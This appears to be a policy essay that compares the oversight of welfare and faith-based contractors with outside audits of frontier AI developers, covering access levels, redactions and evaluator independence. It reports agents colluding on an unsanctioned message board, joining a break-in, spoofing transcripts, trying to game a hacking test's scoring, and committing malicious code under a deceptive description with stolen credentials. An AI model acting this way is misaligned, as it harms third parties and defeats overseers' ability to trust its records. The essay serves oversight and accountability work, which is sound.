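Records are a welfare agency's cheapest tool. A county can require a job-training charity to keep a file on every client, and then read some of them. Britain's auditors learned from a check like this how rarely some Work Programme contractors spoke to their clients. But the provider writes the files, and the check's usefulness depends heavily on who picks the ones the agency reads. A charity that has neglected 15 percent of its 400 clients could pick 20 files that include none of them, but if the county picks 20 at random, it has only about a 4 percent chance of missing them all.

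Site visits can reveal what the files leave out if the agency does not announce them. In Liberia, researchers used spot checks to find out how many teachers were at school. Complaints cost less than site visits because clients see the service every day, but they are less useful when clients are frail or afraid of losing their place.

Commercial confidentiality limits these tools, though mostly for the public. An agency can write a right of inspection into the contract and refuse to pay a provider that withholds its files. Outsiders who want to check the agency's judgement have more trouble. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for government data on how much each shop took in food-stamp payments. The court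 ruled against the newspaper, holding that such figures are confidential if businesses customarily keep them private and give them to the government under an assurance of privacy.

An AI auditor can't inspect anything private unless the developer agrees or a law requires it. The auditor also has no equivalent of the welfare client, because the people an unsafe model might harm can't see how the developer works. The closest substitute is an employee of the developer who is willing to talk.

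### Four steps of access

How much an auditor can find out about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depends on how much access the developer gives the auditor.

The most basic access is to query the model as a customer would, which needs no special permission once the model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the companies' involvement. But if a model refuses an auditor's direct questions about dangerous pathogens, the auditor still doesn't learn whether the model knows the answers or whether a cleverer question would get them out.

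The next step is to test the model without its safeguards, using a version that does not refuse and has no filters on its answers. If this version gives expert help with a weapon, only the safeguards prevent a malicious user from getting that help, so the auditor should attack them hard. If it gives poor help, a broken safeguard matters much less.

A developer can go further and let the auditor examine activity inside the network, read the model's full written reasoning, or test versions from partway through training. The reasoning may show that a model behaved well because it recognised a test. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for a pilot that METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

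Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should examine models before they are finished. Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do serious damage in that period. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier. Apollo evaluates models for a living and wants to become an embedded evaluator, a third-party auditor with nearly as much access as a developer's own staff, so it would benefit if developers accepted the argument. But the timing of the break-in supports the argument, because the agents broke in while they were being tested, and a check shortly before release would have come too late.

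The deepest access covers internal documents and interviews with staff. These show how the company uses its models, including which agents nobody monitors and who can override a safeguard. They can also show whether the company's public statements match its internal ones, which querying the model would not reveal. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

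### What each level of assurance supports

Two auditors with very different access can reach the same conclusion, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell how much access each had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At higher levels, the auditor has to take less on trust from the company.

| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
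|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Whether claims about that system hold up, assuming the company's information is accurate | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, as well as how the system performs | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
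| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, though it could still have deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent working inside the company. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the developer's list of agents. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the list with computing records and ask engineers whether anything was missing. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to find agents the company had deliberately hidden.

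Readers can use the levels to judge how far to trust a clean report. The proposed baseline, AAL-1, is modest, because an audit at that level offers little protection against a developer that wants to mislead its auditor. Such deception would be harder at AAL-2 but still possible.

Even an audit at one of the higher levels can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They recommend that each report state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. An auditor with only two weeks of access can't tell when that happens, which is one reason to want evaluators with continuing access.

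### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the terms of access can determine what an outside body finds. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the data they first received had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They spent six days there in total, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

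The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents seem to have been trying to learn how the scoring software worked for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. The investigators also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A welfare auditor has to allow for a provider that forges its case files. Here the systems under investigation did the forging, so even an honest developer could have handed over false records.

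The inquiry also had serious limits. It covered only 7 to 13 July, although the agents were active before and after those dates. It addressed seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern or how the agents had come to behave this way. The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

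The team had so many messages to read and so little time that it had to use AI to read the records. It relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The model analysing the transcript did not make clear in its write-up that the agent had been deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the model had understated the deception on purpose, but a mistake like this is hard to catch when nobody has time to read the original transcript.

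The inquiry is good evidence of what many of the agents did during one week, and much better than having only OpenAI's account. It provides little evidence of why they did it or how often OpenAI's agents do such things. The Decoder reports that METR has since described a fuller investigation, in which investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. This could take weeks or months, though METR thinks a quick, narrow inquiry can give the public the basic facts sooner.

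### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic has offered METR longer-term access. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and said that Anthropic would do so whether or not others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

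The team's six members received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company could require the team to redact some sensitive findings. METR's next report showed that both accounts can be true.

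That report, published on 5 November, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began two months before the October announcement, so its terms may differ from the embedded team's current terms. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

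METR could publish that conclusion freely, but not the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

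Readers can therefore check only part of the argument. They can examine METR's analysis of a benchmark index, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, a figure that falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. But they have to trust METR about what the interviews and most of the internal data added. In the pilot with four developers earlier in the year, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The secrets in November were probably more valuable, because a competitor could use them to speed up its own research.

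Private access can still change what the public reads. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. An important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke at its own discretion. Anthropic had made the commitment voluntarily, and even the Illinois law would let it choose a different auditor. A developer can also give one outside body access while refusing another. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review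 amid rising AI transparency concerns* that, in the same month as Amodei's promise, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says it does not publish everything its evaluators see because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept. If a red-teaming firm finds a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model, publishing the method before the developer fixes the flaw would put people in danger.

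Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic said its November redactions removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. If so, publishing that information could have sped up a race that already worries safety researchers, so the company had a public reason for secrecy as well as a private one. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from anyone who might disagree with METR's reading of the evidence, and only Anthropic and METR know how much of the hidden material would help a rival.

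The chair of a parliamentary committee in London asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

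Byrne has the stronger argument, unless Anthropic has reason to think the committee would leak. A welfare agency can read a contractor's accounts even when a newspaper can't, and a court can settle a dispute about what the newspaper may see. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the company being assessed decides what everyone else may see. A neutral reviewer who read both the full and redacted versions could at least check that the redactions removed trade secrets and not embarrassing facts.

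The risk of leaks grows with the number of people who hold a secret. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

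A developer can share secrets with an outside body without spreading them widely. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that auditors give full reports to company boards, and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

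### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have proposed rules for such arrangements in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. Their five conditions are:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
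2. Each developer should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact material only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
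4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that will survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.

The letter came after METR's inquiry at OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have been trying to meet its terms. Those terms are still a useful test of both arrangements.

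| Condition | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, August to November |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope | METR took no payment and controlled its main conclusions, but not which evidence it could publish |
| Several evaluators | One team of three people, from two organisations | METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with others in discussion |
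| Openness and limited redaction | METR published its findings and the limits on its work | METR disclosed the redactions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation | Donors protected METR's income, but not its future access | The same |
| Access equal to that of privileged staff | Six days, one week of records and no use of the main model | Employee-like access from October |

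Anthropic comes closer on access and on the number of evaluators. It can redact more than the letter allows, though what it actually removed may have been intellectual property that the letter would protect. The OpenAI case also shows a gap in the fifth condition, because equal access helps only if the developer's own staff can investigate the problem. If OpenAI's researchers could not use the main model, then METR had the same access as they did and still could not run the experiments it needed.

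Some of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work if developers followed it, but others are academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce were among its early adopters. A common standard would spare each evaluator from negotiating its own contract with a much larger company. It would also make unusual restrictions easier to spot. Brundage and colleagues found that the public can rarely see the terms on which developers now grant access.

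### Access and evidence

Even full access would not guarantee a sound audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised access to outside evaluators. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

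METR's two cases support this. At OpenAI, its investigators could read the transcripts but couldn't take them at face value, because of the agents' spoofing and the analysing model's mistakes. At Anthropic, they could see far more, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. When experts disagree about what evidence means, they usually let other experts look at it, but the redactions prevented that.

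An access programme can also make a weak audit look stronger. Readers may give more weight to a report by evaluators with staff badges than to one by outsiders who queried the model, even if the evaluators with badges had no time to test what they were told. Readers need to know what the evaluators checked themselves, what they accepted from the company without checking, and whether another team could repeat the work. METR's table of missing evidence is a good start because it shows sceptical readers where the argument relies on trust.

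### The OpenAI dismissals

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns will come from conversations with staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has made those conversations riskier. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

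The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

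OpenAI disputed this on 9 October, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what the researchers had shared or which procedures they had broken, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A developer has to be able to enforce confidentiality rules, even against its safety staff, because sending an evaluator more than the agreement covers could expose customers' data or help a rival, whatever the researcher's motive.

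But the dismissals could discourage honest conversations even if OpenAI was right about all three. The researchers said they feared that the way the company communicated about their dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. Suppose an engineer knows a monitor often fails, and an evaluator asks how well it works. If the engineer is unsure whether the rules allow an honest answer, staying silent is the safer choice. The evaluator may then report that staff raised no concerns.

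A developer can reduce this risk by telling staff in writing, before the evaluators arrive, which subjects they may discuss and whom to ask when they are unsure. It can also promise not to punish anyone for giving an honest answer to an evaluator who is already bound to keep it confidential. The Forum's letter calls for private conversations with staff and for protecting evaluators from retaliation, but none of its five conditions extends that protection to the employees who talk to them.

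## Mission, ties and independence

An engineer is more likely to speak frankly to an evaluator who is a friend or who shares the same fears about AI. But the same ties can make the evaluator slower to write an unwelcome report. Compassionate conservatives faced a related problem with charities. They wanted charities with their own convictions, so government had to pay them without weakening their beliefs or funding their worship.

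### What charitable choice protected

Large religious charities ran separate secular agencies partly because government grants required it. *Corrupting Charity* (Tanner 2001), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that grants usually also barred them from providing the funded service in a building with religious symbols. One city agency reportedly offered the Salvation Army a contract to help homeless people if it removed "Salvation" from its name.

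The 1996 charitable choice law let a religious provider keep its symbols and governance, but restricted how it could use the government's money. It also let the provider refuse to hire people who did not share its faith, which American law forbids most employers to do. Religious groups already had that freedom when they spent their own money, and the law let them keep it as government contractors. The argument for this is that a charity may not keep its beliefs for long if its staff are indifferent to them.

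Stanley Carlson-Thies of the Center for Public Justice, a Christian policy group, told Christianity Today early in the Bush administration that a ministry with a contract for job training had to spend the money on job training, even if it believed a client's real obstacle was spiritual. If a client showed an interest in religion while writing a résumé, he said, staff could talk about it after class, but they could not make anyone sit through preaching or prayer.

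This worked badly for ministries whose method was religious. Supporters of charitable choice had cited Teen Challenge, a Christian drug-treatment programme, as a leading model. But its Brooklyn branch told Christianity Today that religion was "the heart of the program", which left little for a government to pay for. None of its 156 American centres took government money at the time, although most of their directors would have accepted it for the parts they could keep separate. A ministry leader in Memphis thought government could pay for the doctors and medicines at his group's clinic, but not for its outreach to gangs.

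Clients' protections depended on enforcement. Sheila Kennedy, a professor of law and public policy, and Wolfgang Bielefeld, a specialist in non-profits, led a study of how Indiana, Massachusetts and North Carolina applied the law. Religious providers in Indiana reported that the state checked their finances and management, but none reported checks on religious content. The strongly religious providers also reported more clients who had problems with that content. A client's right to a different provider is of little use unless someone makes sure the client knows about it.

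### How contracts change a charity

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the right. Tanner reported that government supplied two-thirds of Catholic Charities USA's funding, while only about 3 percent of local congregations received any public money for their charitable work. He feared congregations would come to depend on government money as the large charities had, lose their religious character and become "a government program in a clerical collar".

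The Heritage Foundation's *The Seven Deadly Sins of Government Funding* (1997) describes how this happened to charities in Massachusetts, nearly all of which relied on public money for at least 60 percent of their budgets. The Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, founded in 1878, had long helped families before abuse occurred. By the 1980s, most large state contracts paid for investigating families instead. The society accepted these contracts until investigations funded 70 percent of its budget, and its board felt that this work had contaminated the mission. The legislature then barred most non-profits from child-protection work, so the society lost the money and had to reorganise and look for donors.

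A group of Boston settlement houses tried to end a contract under which the state sent abused and neglected children to its summer camps, which had no intensive counselling or therapy. When the director said that the contract was not meeting the children's needs, a state official reminded her of the group's $2 million in day-care contracts and made clear that it could not keep those without the camps. The group renewed. Local knowledge was one of the main reasons for delegating to charities, but this charity told the state what it knew and could not act on it without losing its day-care contracts.

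The political scientists Steven Rathgeb Smith and Michael Lipsky offered a more general explanation in *Nonprofits for Hire* (1993). A community charity responds to the people it feels closest to, and can treat similar cases differently. A government has to justify unequal treatment, so its contracts specify who qualifies and what they receive. Charities that depend on those contracts gradually come to resemble the agency that funds them, and one another. For example, the Massachusetts society relied heavily on volunteers until the state demanded credentialed staff, which made volunteers harder to use.

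The Massachusetts cases come from a critic's interviews in one state, so they show that contracts can change an agency's mission but not how often this happens. *Should We Have Faith in Faith?*, Kennedy's review of the evidence ten years after the 1996 law, cites a study of four religious AIDS organisations in New York. Two became secular and two adopted a more ecumenical faith. Government funding was only one of the causes. The review also cites a national survey from 1993–94 that supports the defenders. Among child and family agencies that called themselves clearly religious, 82 percent took public money, and a strong majority of those reported no trouble with officials over religious practices. However, an agency that had already toned down its religion would have had little trouble to report.

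Defenders can also point out that applying is voluntary. Few new groups applied, and Kennedy's review found no state where religious providers' share of social service contracts had risen significantly.

### Discrimination and political favour

Critics on the left objected that religious hiring made taxpayers fund jobs that many of them could not get because of their faith. In Georgia, the state and a Methodist children's home settled a lawsuit over this by agreeing that the home could keep hiring on religious grounds for posts it paid for itself, but not for tax-funded posts. This rule is sensible for a large charity but would be awkward for a small one that pays the same person from both sources.

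A grant can also free an organisation's own money for other uses. If a church already spends $50,000 of its donations on a soup kitchen and the government takes over the cost, the church can spend that $50,000 on worship, even though no public money pays for worship directly. Tanner raised this objection, but it would apply to almost any grant to an organisation that does more than one thing.

John DiIulio, the first head of Bush's faith-based office, replied that the policy would simply end discrimination against religious providers. Tanner took this argument seriously, because a government that buys a service should not reject a qualified bidder for being religious. But he doubted that politicians would be neutral between religions. In 1995, federal contracts that paid the Nation of Islam to guard public housing caused an uproar in Congress. As a candidate, Bush said that he could not see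 public money going to programmes with "spite and hate" at their core. Many people would agree, but officials then have to decide which beliefs count as hate.

David Kuo, the faith-based office's former deputy director, argued in *Tempting Faith* (2006) that politics had corrupted its work. He wrote that the office held events with Republican candidates in close races before the 2002 elections, and that a grant reviewer had told him about scoring non-Christian groups zero. The White House disputed his account, which rests heavily on his own recollections. But Olasky, whose book had helped inspire the policy, also complained that money went to friends of the powerful.

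### Whether mission improved results

Supporters often claimed that religious providers outperformed secular ones. Kennedy and Bielefeld tested this among providers in Indiana that trained welfare recipients for work. They scored each provider on eight measures of religious influence and counted it as faith-based if it scored on at least one. They ran the comparison with and without five new religious providers, in case inexperience had affected the results.

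Faith-based and secular providers placed similar shares of their clients in jobs, at similar hourly wages. About 40 percent of all trainees found work, and they earned an average of $6.88 an hour. The main difference was in hours. For each extra point on the faith scale, a client who found a job was 7 percentage points less likely to work at least 35 hours a week. If that relationship held along the whole scale, employed clients of a provider that scored 5 would be 28 points less likely to work full-time than those of one that scored 1, a large gap given that only 44.5 percent of all employed clients worked full-time. Clients of faith-based providers were also less likely to get health insurance through their jobs.

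The study does not prove that religion makes job training worse. It covered one service in one state and did not assign clients at random, so the religious providers may have served people who were harder to place or who wanted fewer hours. It also compared only government contractors. If the most fervent ministries stayed away from contracts, as Teen Challenge did, the study missed the providers that supporters made their strongest claims about.

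Kennedy's review describes an earlier study of heroin users in which those who willingly joined intensely religious programmes did better than those in conventional ones. But a methadone programme with a religious component did worse than the secular programmes, perhaps because many people joined it only for the methadone. The researchers concluded that personal motivation was the best predictor of success. A purchaser may therefore credit a religious programme with good results that are due to the motivation of the people who chose it.

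### The dispute over METR

Many AI evaluators also have a mission. METR describes its own as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it is particularly concerned that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Such a conviction is useful when purchasers cannot see how hard an evaluator works, because an evaluator who fears a catastrophe has a personal reason to search hard for dangerous faults. It may also attract skilled people to a non-profit when AI companies would pay them much more.

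Many people in AI safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the field. Those links became a political liability in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about the technology.

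*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too closely tied to the top AI companies. METR was an obvious target for this criticism because it had just investigated the Hugging Face break-in. One of the lead investigators of the break-in was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

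Two days before Curi's report, SE Gyges published a longer case against METR. It began with METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that METR would probably fail the same test. Gyges also doubted that an organisation with about 35 employees could keep track of what thousands of people at Anthropic were doing.

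The post then traced the funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that the money had been meant for METR all along but admitted having no proof.

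METR replied to Curi that it took no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people who had worked at a developer were well placed to evaluate its models.

The reply about timing answers the most serious charge, because the investigator was not married to a board member during the inquiry. A stricter rule would also cover any appointment under discussion at the time. The small size of the field explains why evaluators have these ties, but the ties could still affect their judgement. Gyges drew the first objection from METR's own report, so an evaluator that disclosed less might have looked more independent.

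METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a good test for these cases, in which staff list every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies the test to the whole field by replacing the AI companies with BP and Shell. Few people would trust an environmental inspector if oil investors funded the charities that paid for it and its staff moved back and forth between the two. The comparison is a fair test of public confidence, but it cannot show whether any particular finding was wrong.

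### Money, access, careers and belief

The dispute involved four kinds of dependence, and they need different remedies.

| Dependence | What an evaluator may fear losing | Likely effect on its findings | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees or donations | Favours whatever the funders prefer | Several unconnected funders, each with a published share |
| Access | Models, records and interviews | Favours the developer | A legal right of access |
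| Careers | Future jobs and friendships at a developer | Favours the developer | Recusal and waiting periods |
| Belief | Confidence in its own view of AI, and the respect of people who share it | Favours the conclusion it already expects | Published evidence and reviewers who disagree |

METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but Transluce accepts them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of the lab's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted, and none came from the companies themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work.

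A reader who knows the 32 percent figure can decide how much to discount Transluce's findings about Anthropic. A ban like METR's is stricter, but it still lets an investor in a developer give through a foundation. Bak-Coleman (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has a similar gap because it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

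**Access.** Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first part, but any evaluator of unreleased models depends on the developer for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a new Anthropic model. METR explained that it had written the first draft, that Anthropic had been able to edit it, and that METR had approved the final text.

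METR has still contradicted Anthropic in public under terms like these. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR can disagree with its host. But the Boston settlement houses had no trouble with the state until they tried to end a contract, and METR's disagreement did Anthropic little harm, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a report threatened a profitable release.

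The prospect of a job at a developer can influence evaluators even if no one offers a bribe. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and could earn $800,000 at a developer. If a harsh report would reduce the chance of a job offer by 5 percentage points, it costs its author an expected $30,000 a year. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, the cases where this pressure would be greatest.

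American law partly addresses conflicts of interest in financial auditing. Since the Enron scandal, it has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance officials worked on its audit at that firm in the previous year. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. A ban on hiring former developer staff would go too far, because they know where a company's weak points are likely to be. An evaluator could instead keep them off reviews of their old employer for a few years and let them work on reviews of its competitors, provided they had no stake in the result.

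Shared fear of catastrophe can bias an evaluator's reports. They may be too harsh because the evaluator sees danger in ambiguous evidence, or too lenient because it trusts a developer whose leaders talk about the same dangers. Either bias can arise without a payment or a friendship, so a rule about donations will not cover it.

This matters more when the measurements are poor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Cotra notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator therefore has to rely partly on judgement, and its beliefs will affect that judgement. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that people who do not share the evaluator's views can examine it. Anthropic's redactions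 in November limited how much of the evidence METR could make public.

Evaluators with other backgrounds can also help. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out questions such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Such a firm may worry less about losing control of AI and more about ordinary failures. It has its own commercial interests, but they differ from METR's interests, so the two are less likely to overlook the same problem.

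A buyer of AI evaluations could treat belief much as charitable choice did. It could accept evaluators with strong views, require them to show their evidence, and make sure readers also hear from someone with different views. Indiana's experience suggests that somebody would have to check that this happened.

### The US government's testing centre

A public evaluator avoids some of these problems, since its staff do not need donations and the law can forbid them to own shares in the companies they test. But it depends on politicians. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes the troubles of the small Commerce Department centre that assesses new AI models. The centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

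Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's ties to the White House had recently become closer, because CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

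The report does not identify any finding that the White House changed, so either side could still prove right. But the centre has few defences if an official tries to change one. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its work with developers also grew out of voluntary agreements, so it needs the companies' cooperation as well as the administration's support.

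The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Whether an evaluator under political pressure publishes its findings may matter more than whom it reports to. Outsiders can compare published findings with those of METR or the British institute and ask about any that look unusually mild. Without publication, they cannot tell whether the centre has found nothing, found something alarming or done no work. METR has secured the right to disclose when Anthropic redacts its reports. Congress could give the centre a similar protection by requiring it to publish its findings and to state when an official has removed something from them.

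## Finding capable providers and judging their work

Requiring an evaluator to publish its findings does little good if the evaluator lacked the skill to find the main danger and readers can't tell. Contracting out work requires capable providers and a purchaser who can judge what they produce. The Bush administration assumed that many capable religious groups already existed and that federal rules were keeping them out. If so, many should have come forward once the rules changed.

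### Who took up welfare contracts after 1996

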